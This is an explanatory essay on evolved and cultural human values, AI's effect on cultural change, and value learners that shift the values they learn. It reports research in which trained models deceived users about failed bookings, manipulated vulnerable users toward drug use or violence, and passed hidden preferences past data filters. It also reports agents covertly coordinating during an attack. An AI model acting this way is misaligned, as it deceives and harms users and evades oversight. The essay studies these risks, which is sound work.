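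An ordering of outcomes also does not determine how much risk to take. Suppose two AI systems both rank a better world above the present one and the present one above extinction. A cautious system scores the three outcomes 100, 99 and 0, and a bold one scores them 100, 50 and 0. A plan with a 90 percent chance of the better world and a 10 percent chance of extinction has an expected score of 90 for both. The cautious system therefore keeps the present world, and the bold one carries out the plan. Dearnaley would treat survival as a constraint that comes before everything else and avoid other choices that people might regret and could not reverse. This is sensible advice, but a system could not derive it from the ordering alone.

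### Values that no longer suit the environment

Humans evolved mostly as hunter-gatherers in Africa, and their liking for sugar and fat now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. Dearnaley expects a value learner to consider how to handle such cases. It could let people eat what they like, act on the preferences they would have if they had evolved in present conditions, or look for a compromise. It could also develop better versions of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite.

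Dearnaley says evolutionary psychology can't answer this question because it makes its best predictions about species in equilibrium with their surroundings. He looks instead at what societies already do, which is to leave people alone when little is at stake and turn to nagging, warning labels and social pressure as the stakes rise. Most people welcome this because they like sugar but don't want to die. He concludes that an AI system should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had evolved further, perhaps extrapolating only a limited distance. A commenter pointed out that this was continuous with extrapolated volition, not an alternative to it. Dearnaley agreed that his subtitle had oversimplified, and said that the ability to revise one's values on reflection is an evolved human trait.

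How much this fallback matters depends on how many modern choices involve a mismatch, and it could be most of them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, had no pensions or embryo screening. Evolution is also a poor guide to which values need correcting. By the standard of reproduction, wanting two children when one could raise six is a worse failure than craving sugar, but few people who think it over consider a small family a malfunction. If people decide by reflection that the sugar craving needs correcting and the preference for a small family doesn't, then their reflection determines the target of value learning.

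### Disagreement and minorities

In the same discussion, a commenter objected that human values conflict with one another. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share and does not address the rest. Inherited rules about upbringing might explain some of the remaining disagreement. He later acknowledged that he had not said what to do if 96 to 98 percent of people held the shared values for genetic reasons and the others had different genes. The commenter answered that, for values people cannot satisfy individually, politics suggests a split closer to 50–50.

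Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a minimal target in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They think a large majority of people would press a button to stop all life on Earth from dying, and that nobody has to settle every moral question before acting to prevent it. That is a good answer when the goal is to avoid catastrophe. But an AI system that ran hospitals would also need a policy on euthanasia, one of the questions on which national values have moved furthest apart. Evolved values might not favour any of the available policies.

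### Tribalism and dominance

The commenter also warned that human values include ambition and a desire for dominance, so an AI system that copied them would be dangerous. Dearnaley agrees that a system should not copy all human values, and argues that it should want people to survive and prosper but have no survival instinct of its own. This answers the worry about the system's motives, but the system would still have to serve people who want to dominate one another.

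The commenter then argued that a target based on evolutionary psychology would favour the tribe, because concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should count the whole species as their tribe, since the instinct to limit concern to a small group has become harmful. He may well be right, but his conclusion comes from reasoning about modern conditions, and many intelligent people still limit their concern to their own nation.

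Yudkowsky and Soares think concern for everyone owes much to luck. For the biological part, they guess that early humans predicted each other by using their own brains as a model, and that the feelings they simulated affected their own, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. The cultural part may have depended on religion. The Christian belief that God made all people helped to end slavery, and it may have spread partly because it obliged believers to send missionaries abroad. They would like to think that humanity could have reached universal concern another way, but they doubt that history supports this. They add that few societies have tested whether such concern can last a century or two without religion.

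This sketch simplifies a complicated history. Many Christians owned slaves and defended slavery from scripture, so the belief was not enough by itself. We also can't tell from a single course of events whether another would have worked. But if the sketch is roughly right, a value learner that discarded what culture had added to human nature would lose one of the values its designers most wanted to keep.

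### Separating genes from culture

To follow Dearnaley's definition, researchers would have to tell evolved values from learned ones. The usual statistic for this sort of question is heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. If V_G is the variation due to genes and V_E the variation due to environment, then in the simplest case

heritability = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

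Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (2022), explain that heritability depends on the culture in which researchers measure it. For instance, genes for pale skin should have less influence on who gets skin cancer where everybody uses sunscreen. In a twin study they cite, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 among Australian kindergarten children but only 0.33 among Swedish and Norwegian ones. A year later it was 0.80 in Australia and 0.79 in Scandinavia. Australian schools begin to teach reading in kindergarten and Scandinavian schools a year later, so before that the Scandinavian children's scores depended heavily on how much their parents taught them. If genetic variation among the Scandinavian children stayed the same, environmental variation fell from about 2 times the genetic variation to about 0.27 times once they all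 had similar lessons.

Social values can also change how heritable a behaviour is. Uchiyama and colleagues report that the heritability of fertility rose greatly in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, probably because new values gave people more choice about having children. The twin samples used to estimate heritability are also narrow. In a review of nearly all twin studies from 1958 to 2012, 94 percent of the twin pairs came from Western populations and another 4 percent from north-east Asia.

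Heritability couldn't identify a shared human nature even with perfect samples, because it measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences. Almost everyone has two legs for genetic reasons, but most variation in the number of legs comes from accidents, so the heritability of having two legs is close to zero. Dearnaley therefore doesn't need the statistic. Researchers could instead look for a shared human nature by comparing infants, other primates and societies that have had little contact with each other.

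Uchiyama and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that many human adaptations are cultural rather than genetic. Human jaws are too weak and human guts too short for a life without cooked food, but people have no genes for making fire and have to learn it from others. Dearnaley says that one description of human values fits inside the genome. If values resemble cooking, that description is incomplete because it leaves out the part that culture supplies. That part may also be growing. Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, propose that cultural adaptation is gradually replacing genetic adaptation, though this is still a hypothesis.

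### Whether evolved values are worth keeping

Evolution can explain why people hold a value without giving them any reason to keep it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped people reproduce, which need not be what is right. Some philosophers apply the argument to all of morality, which Dale and Saad regard as arguably the least plausible version. Others apply it only to particular values, such as retribution, selfishness or favouring our own species.

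Dearnaley can answer this objection because he describes what people value and makes no claim about moral truth, and a description can't be unjustified in the way a moral belief can. But Dale and Saad argue that a target made of human preferences is still open to the objection if people would want an AI system to consider where their preferences came from. Dearnaley's fallback is what people would want if they knew more, including where their values came from. Some of them might then give up their taste for revenge. Using cultural values instead of evolved ones would not avoid the problem, since people also copy values for reasons unrelated to whether the values are good, such as the prestige of the person they copy.

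An AI system might take such arguments too far. If it learned to discount people's preference for their own species because of its tribal origins, it might also discount their love of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad think it safer for a system to respond too little to these arguments than too much, provided that people can correct it later. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which would act only when a large share of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 argue as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Such a parliament would suit decisions that can wait, but would be too slow for driving on a motorway.

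### What an anchor could exclude

Evolved human nature would be most useful for catching gross errors. A system that learned from behaviour might infer from the hours people spend alone with screens that children would do well in separate, comfortable rooms with good software. Sarma and Hay's account of care and separation would be a reason to doubt this before trying it on any child. The same knowledge counts against plans to sedate everybody or to abolish families. The system could not use it to decide whether the village should feed the shepherd, how much freedom to trade for cohesion, or what risks to take for a better future.

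Evolved human nature is also a less fixed basis for value learning than the slow pace of genetic change suggests. A typical selected variant takes thousands of years to become common, but a drug can weaken an appetite within weeks. For an AI system tasked with satisfying human drives, changing them might be easier. Dearnaley mentions better versions of Ozempic as one possible response to mismatch. Many people would be glad of a drug that removed a craving they regret, but far fewer would want one that removed grief for a dead child, even though neither drug would change their genes.

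## How AI systems take part in cultural change

People often change what others want by talking, teaching and setting an example, and AI systems now do some of the talking and teaching. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. The group includes Joseph Henrich, Richard McElreath and Alberto Acerbi, who have all studied how people copy one another. They argue that AI affects each process through which culture evolves: the appearance of new variants, their transmission between people, and selection among them.

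### Where machines enter cultural evolution

The clearest case of a machine producing something new comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the world champion, Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human would play its 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. It had trained partly by playing against itself, so it could discover moves outside the human tradition. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to play moves unlike those of either the program or earlier players.

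People do not always keep what a machine discovers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an AI system's better but unintuitive solution, but later learners dropped it. Brinkmann (2025) found in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* that such strategies can last if people can learn them, teach them and see that they work better.

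Go players soon find out whether a move works, but there is usually no such test for a value. A value that began with a machine would have to spread for some other reason, perhaps because it was easy to remember or came from a source people respected. Language models also learn mainly to reproduce human writing, whereas AlphaGo learned partly from its own games, so the moral ideas they produce are more likely to be familiar, or new combinations of familiar ideas, than as novel as move 37.

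Transmission may matter more for values. A teacher reaches dozens of children at a time, while a chatbot can give much the same answer to millions of people. Brinkmann and colleagues see benefits in this, since language models can make recorded knowledge easier to find and have helped revive languages close to extinction. But the models represent languages and communities poorly when they have little of their text to learn from, and editing with such a model could make those communities' writing less distinctive.

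Models can also pass traits to one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model with a certain preference produced unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, even after the data was aggressively filtered to remove any reference to it. This kind of transmission has no obvious equivalent in human culture, and it means that developers who inspect training data for unwanted values could miss some of them.

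Machines influence cultural selection by filtering what people see and whom they meet. Recommender systems suggest whom to follow on X, whom to date on Tinder and whom to work with through LinkedIn. Many rank items by popularity, which gives a further advantage to what is already common. X's suggestions of whom to follow mostly benefited users who were already popular, reinforcing the tendency of prestige to attract more prestige. Systems designed to hold attention often promote moral outrage, and people who see a lot of it may conclude that others approve of expressing it.

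People also exert selection on AI systems. Raters reward some chatbot answers over others during training, and customers choose among products. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that these pressures can favour whatever pleases people, including appealing falsehoods and repetition of the user's own views. A chatbot may therefore strengthen its user's existing opinions as well as introduce new ones.

### Technology or participant

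In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies. As *Technohybridism* (2026) and Guilbeault and colleagues summarise the argument, a large model has more in common with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than with a person. It condenses and reorganises what people have produced, and loses some of it. A market price similarly combines the plans of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, without recording why the buyers wanted the goods.

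On this view, a model can change a culture without intentions of its own if many people rely on the same summary and that summary leaves some things out. If a model describes weddings by what most of them have in common, couples who ask it for advice will hear less about the customs particular to their own community.

The comparison with the printing press works less well for AI systems that act by themselves. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include Evans, mention an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, found one another, set up a message board and coordinated through abbreviated messages. The researchers accept Farrell's description but also treat AI systems as a new kind of participant, with patterns of cooperation and competition that differ from those of people.

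Guilbeault and colleagues propose an "uncertainty principle" for AI and culture, named after Werner Heisenberg's principle in physics. They argue that the more precisely AI can measure the current state of a culture, the harder it becomes to predict how the culture will change, because people use the same models to influence it. For example, a pollster may identify a new cluster of voters and advise a campaign on how to address them. If the campaign's messages change those voters' opinions, the pollster's description of the cluster goes out of date.

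This analogy is partly playful, and no equation determines how much predictability must be lost for a given gain in precision. Better measurement can also improve prediction if nobody acts on it, or if people use it to keep things as they are. According to the review, prediction over limited periods is still possible. The AI assistant in the food-sharing camp was in the position the review describes, since it measured values that its own advice had helped to produce.

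### Effects on how people write

The best evidence that AI is making culture more uniform concerns writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts across three studies in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). In one study, they measured how much the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts varied in each month from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance declined in all three kinds of text. It had already been declining in the abstracts, but the decline became nearly three times as steep.

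Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles, perhaps because editors already enforced a common style. The result for the stories is fragile because the test estimated about forty coefficients from only about sixty months of data. Shifts in who posts online could also have affected the variance.

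A controlled test gives firmer evidence about the cause. The researchers had three language models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The meaning stayed almost the same, but the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the type of text. These percentages apply when a model rewrites every text, and do not estimate how much human writing as a whole has changed. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are several generations old.

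The rewriting also altered clues to the writer's personality and social background. This is a problem for a value learner that relies on text. If people with different outlooks all use the same model to polish their letters, the system may infer more agreement than exists, even though nobody's outlook has changed.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, examined whose style people move towards when they write with AI suggestions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity in meaning between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale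 where 1 is the maximum. The Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' usual style than the Americans did towards the Indians'.

The leave requests changed most. A simple classifier could tell which country a writer came from in 83 percent of the emails written without AI, but in only 60 percent of those written with it. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55 percent of the emails written with AI. The first festival the system suggested was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used the suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

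These numbers come from a small study. Its significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations although the same people wrote many of them, so the reported certainty is too high. The direction of the effect is still plausible. However, a writer who leaves Laxmi out of an essay may still worship her.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Ideas, designs and texts produced with AI were more alike, by an average of 0.334 standard deviations according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If we pick one similarity score at random from each condition, the score from the AI users will be higher about 59 percent of the time. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such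 as improving public transport. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that it seemed to carry over to later tasks without AI, but that only a few studies had tested this.

Using a different company's model may not add much variety. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. A single model's answers looked original, but the models' answers resembled each other more than the people's did. When the researchers made the models choose words more randomly, the answers became nonsensical. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) also reports that adding randomness is not enough to restore lost variety.

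### Effects on opinions

Writing with an AI system can also change what people say they believe. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, some with an assistant set up to favour social media, and some with one set up to criticise it. Surveyed immediately afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted people's answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

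Laziness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent noticed.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers with an assistant spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept its suggestions, which left less for forming their own ideas. They felt in control because they could always edit the text. But even someone who rejects a suggestion has had to think about the topic the way the suggestion framed it.

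In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended the work to more serious questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and the shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called it reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

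The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so the results show what a biased assistant can do, not what ordinary assistants usually do. People asked for their opinion minutes after writing an essay may also try to sound consistent with it, so it matters how long the shift lasts. Liu Xia (2026), in *Is AI Making Culture and Cognition Homogeneous?*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily based on a report in Nature, writes that an assistant's influence was still visible in a survey some weeks later. This second-hand account gives no figures. If it is right, the shift is more than a brief attempt to be consistent with the essay, but weeks are still short compared with the four-year panels in which most Americans returned to settled opinions.

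An effect that fades can still matter if people keep renewing it. Someone who writes with the same biased assistant every working day may never spend enough weeks away from it for their old opinion to return.

AI systems can also influence people by open argument. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and Margetts in which AI was as persuasive as humans, and several experiments in which politically biased AI shifted the opinions of people reading news. An AI system's answer can sway people even without an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or happy. They changed their answer in 33 percent of cases where an AI system disagreed and in almost none where it agreed.

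### From opinions to values

An opinion can change without any change in the values behind it. In one of the recent experiments, the assistant completed a sentence about the death penalty by saying that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader who already cared about the constitution might turn against the death penalty because she had learned something about the law, or thought she had. Like Miriam with her flu vaccine, she should change back if she later learned that the claim was wrong.

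To detect a change in values, researchers could randomly assign people to use assistants with different outlooks for months. They could measure people's priorities before the trial, at the end and again a year later, using decisions made without an assistant. The writing experiments had a different purpose. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short version of Schwartz's survey of values, but only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed. The groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values, all except benevolence and self-direction.

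Some results concern preferences, which are closer to values than wording is. No Indian participant who wrote without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 who wrote with it did, and sushi was one of the system's usual first suggestions. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54 percent without AI and 44 percent with it. Both differences are too small to be strong evidence in groups of this size. The psychologist Sandra Matz, quoted in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, argues that language models make people's decisions more alike because the models tend towards the most likely answer, whether people ask which film to watch or what colour to paint a wall.

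AI systems can also change culture more gradually, by influencing norms. If most employees let an assistant draft their requests for leave, a new employee will mostly see requests in that style and may conclude that this is the proper way to write one. She would then be following a norm that an AI system had helped to establish, even if she never used one. Over time she might come to see the older style as rude. Repeating House and colleagues' experiment on sharing, with a chatbot in place of the local adult in the video, would help show whether children treat a machine as a source of norms.

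If people form most of their priorities while they are young, as Inglehart's theory holds, AI systems could have little effect on the values of today's adults and a large effect on those of children who grow up with chatbots. A trial with adults could then find no effect even though a substantial change had begun among children.

### Why cultures may resist

Alberto Acerbi is less worried than many of his colleagues. According to Liu, he points out that globalisation has reduced diversity by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, and that many now avoid words and phrases that could make their writing seem machine-generated. A style may therefore lose its appeal if it spreads too widely.

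Go offers some support for this view, since the players who learned from AlphaGo also invented their own moves. AI might even divide people more than it unites them. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a "Tower of Babel" scenario in which each person's assistant adapts to that person's outlook, and people have less and less in common.

But people can only resist an influence they notice. A writer can delete a phrase that sounds machine-written and still keep the opinion that came with it. The participants who found biased suggestions reasonable had no reason to assert their independence. So the wish to be distinctive is likely to protect people's style better than their opinions or values.

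Conformity could also give local customs some protection, but only up to a point. In the earlier model of conformist copying, suppose that nobody in a town follows some custom, but an AI assistant always recommends it. In each round of learning, 2 percent of people take the assistant's advice and the rest copy one another with a conformity strength of 0.2. The custom spreads to 14 percent of the town and stops, because at that point conformity removes followers as fast as the assistant adds them. If 3 percent take the advice, the assistant adds followers faster than conformity removes them, and the whole town eventually adopts the custom. A small increase in reliance on the assistant could thus end a long period in which it seemed to have little influence.

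### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a longer-term concern. The paper argues that cultural variants have until now needed people to carry them, which has limited how far a culture could depart from human interests. Some variants, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they helped their carriers. Others exploited human weaknesses, but those that did too much harm tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed.

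Earlier technologies left people in control of cultural change. A printing press copies a pamphlet, but a person has to write it, and other people have to read it and care enough to pass it on. AI systems could eventually write, select, distribute and read cultural material themselves. Variants could then succeed because machines process and reproduce them easily, whether or not they suit people.

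Suppose a harmful belief ruins its believers faster than it wins converts, so that their share of the population falls by 5 percent each round. The share will halve about every 14 rounds, and the belief will die out. Now suppose that AI systems, which the belief doesn't harm, keep passing it to 1 percent of non-believers each round. The share of believers will settle at about 17 percent, and the belief will go on ruining people indefinitely.

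The paper gives the milder example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it easily. But the companies noticed, and most now adjust their products to prevent it, so human selection still worked against it.

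Societies have taken decades to recognise the harm that spam, online radicalisation and addictive media can do, and to develop habits that limit it. If AI systems produce and test new variants much faster, a harmful one could spread before people learn to deal with it. This could happen even if the systems only tried to please people, because what appeals to people immediately may be bad for them in the long run.

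In this account, human culture could flourish but lose influence, much as many Indigenous artists in North America produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In a more extreme outcome, culture would develop mainly among machines, and people could neither follow it nor benefit from it.

The old limit on harmful culture was weaker than the argument may suggest. A value can spread through prestige even when its holders have fewer children, and competition between groups can take many generations to remove a bad custom. Societies have also kept practices such as slavery for centuries without collapsing. People have often abandoned harmful customs because they thought and argued about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* recognises this as a separate way of keeping culture in line with human interests, but it will last only as long as people's judgements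 still affect what spreads. The forecast also depends on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

### Mating, fertility and embryo selection

AI might eventually affect human genes too, by influencing who has children, with whom and how many. Dating services already use recommender systems to suggest partners. If these mostly pair people who are alike, they will change how genetic variants combine in children but will not by themselves make any variant more common. A variant becomes more common only if some people leave more descendants than others.

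AI companions could affect human genetic evolution. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that some people now have AI romantic partners, which offer affection and patience that are hard to find elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of people take to such companions and have a fifth fewer children as a result, and that genes account for 30 percent of the variation in how readily people do so. Under the standard formula for selection on a trait influenced by many genes, the share who would take to them would fall from 30 percent to about 29 in the next generation. Changes in the products or in attitudes toward their users could easily have a larger effect within a year.

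Such selection would need many generations to change human dispositions noticeably, and no feature of today's AI companions is likely to last that long. The fall in births would affect society much sooner than the genetic change.

Embryo selection could work faster. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can compare their embryos with the same kind of genetic predictor that Akbari and colleagues applied to ancient DNA. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is about 0.7 times that of the population, so the highest-scoring of five embryos will be, on average, about 0.8 population standard deviations above the average for that couple's children. Choosing that embryo could shift a score within one family by about as much as the average schizophrenia score changed over ten thousand years in West Eurasia.

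The effect on the population would depend on how many parents made such a choice. If parents made it for one birth in a hundred, and all selected for the same trait, the population average would move by less than 0.01 standard deviations per generation. The trait would change less than the predictor, because the predictor captures only some of the genetic influences on it.

AI could make embryo selection cheaper and its genetic predictions more accurate, and could advise parents on which traits to select. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but parents would choose according to their values at the time. If many parents consulted the same few AI assistants, the advice could push the next generation's genes in one direction before anyone knew whether those children would share the values that guided the selection.

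## What happens when a value learner influences the values it learns

An AI system can change people's values by accident. In the food-sharing camp, the assistant recommended the freezer only because most households already used one. But developers also train systems to score well on people's reactions, such as clicks or ratings. This training can favour a system that changes people's values if doing so would raise its score.

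### Making users easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described an early form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Suppose a news site trains a system to predict which articles its readers will click. The system's predictions can improve because it learns more about the readers, or because its recommendations make the readers more predictable, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual tastes. The researchers called this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

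Many training methods judge each prediction separately, so they don't reward a system for making later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the method can remove this protection. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. Programs trained to maximize only the current round's score avoided that move, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many programs then chose the move, because copies that had raised their own later scores did better overall and were kept.

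On a simulated news site, the same addition made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers built in the assumption that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so the simulation can't show how strong such effects are in real life. They also tried moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

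### Rewards that depend on the system's actions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the problem to AI systems in general. The usual mathematical model of decisions gives the system one fixed reward function. Theirs gives a person a different reward function R_θ for each "cognitive state" θ, which covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. At each step, the system takes an action a in a situation s, and the person scores the result using R_θ. The probability of what comes next is

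T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ is the next situation and θ′ the person's next cognitive state. Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action can change the standard by which the person judges its next action.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. A system that maximises Bob's total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it always to, so no course of action is best by both standards.

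We can't tell from the numbers which Bob the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics, such as one where Bob hates running but comes to love it after a coach persuades him to try. They compared eight standards for judging a system and found a problem with each.

| Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
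| The person's view at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The person's view at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The views the person would have developed without the system | Rules out improving on those views, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person's view at each moment, with a ban on altering how views develop | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
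| The person's immediate reaction only | Can still reward clickbait, and prevents planning |
| One view that developers pick as correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still lead the person away from that view |
| Every view the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges by a person's initial view gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it can still change the person's values and then act against the new ones. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into writing and keep him at it, even though he would then score every further step at −10.

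Shortening the planning period also solves only part of the problem. It rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training on human feedback to judging by the person's view at the end, since raters score an answer after reading it. This gives the system a reason to flatter raters or hide information from them.

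These toy examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Three of the eight standards also assume that developers can say what people would have been like without the system, or what it means for the system to do nothing. Both are hard to define for an assistant that millions of people consult every day. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no neat solution exists. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

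### Training on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such behaviour in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed ticket bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the failure and gave bad news low ratings. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for them. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded such answers, it learned to identify those users from clues about their character, give them harmful answers, and behave properly with everyone else. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

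The simulated users were also language models, and the researchers had described some of them as gullible, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. In most settings, the model exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had, without changing what they valued. The case closest to Bob's involved users who were undecided about, for example, trying a cigarette. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

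### An assistant that holds its user back

An AI system that gains nothing by changing people may still affect their values by reflecting their past back at them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Three lists of numbers describe each user. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best in present conditions. E might change gradually as the population ages and more families have to care for elderly relatives, or suddenly after a technological breakthrough.

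At each step, the assistant updates its model:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The learning rate λ is 0.1 by default, so M moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values. Meanwhile the user's values change too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + k(S(t) − V(t)) + noise

The α term is the assistant's pull towards its model of the user. The w term is what the user learns from experience of the world, and the k term is the pull of S, the average values of the user's social contacts. The noise term represents random exploration. By default, α is 0.1, and w and k are both 0.05.

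Suppose that E moves steadily by v = 0.002 per step, and leave out social contacts and noise. In the long run, V and M move as fast as E but stay some distance behind it. M moves by λ times the gap between user and assistant, so for M to keep up, that gap must be 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. The assistant then pulls the user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. To advance by 0.002 despite this pull, the user has to learn 0.004 per step from the world. Since she covers a twentieth of her distance from E each step, that distance must be 0.08. The general formula is

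lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

Without the assistant, she would need to learn only 0.002 per step, and the lag would be 0.04. The assistant therefore leaves her 40 steps behind the world instead of 20. The model doesn't specify how long a step is. If a step is a month, she is more than three years behind instead of less than two.

The effect of the assistant's influence is clearer after sudden changes in E. In the simulations, users took longer to recover when α was larger, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The following figures come from the equations for a single user, with the other settings at their defaults. After a jump in E, she covers half the distance in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with α at 0.1, and 80 with α at 0.5.

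Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, a state in which values can hardly change, whether or not people would endorse that. But they prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in their model. One of their simulations ends 120 steps after an extreme shock, when a user with α at 0.5 would still have more than a third of the distance to cover, so these users seem trapped. Lock-in in the basic model is therefore a long delay, which becomes lasting only if new shocks keep arriving before people have adjusted to the old ones.

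### The trust trap

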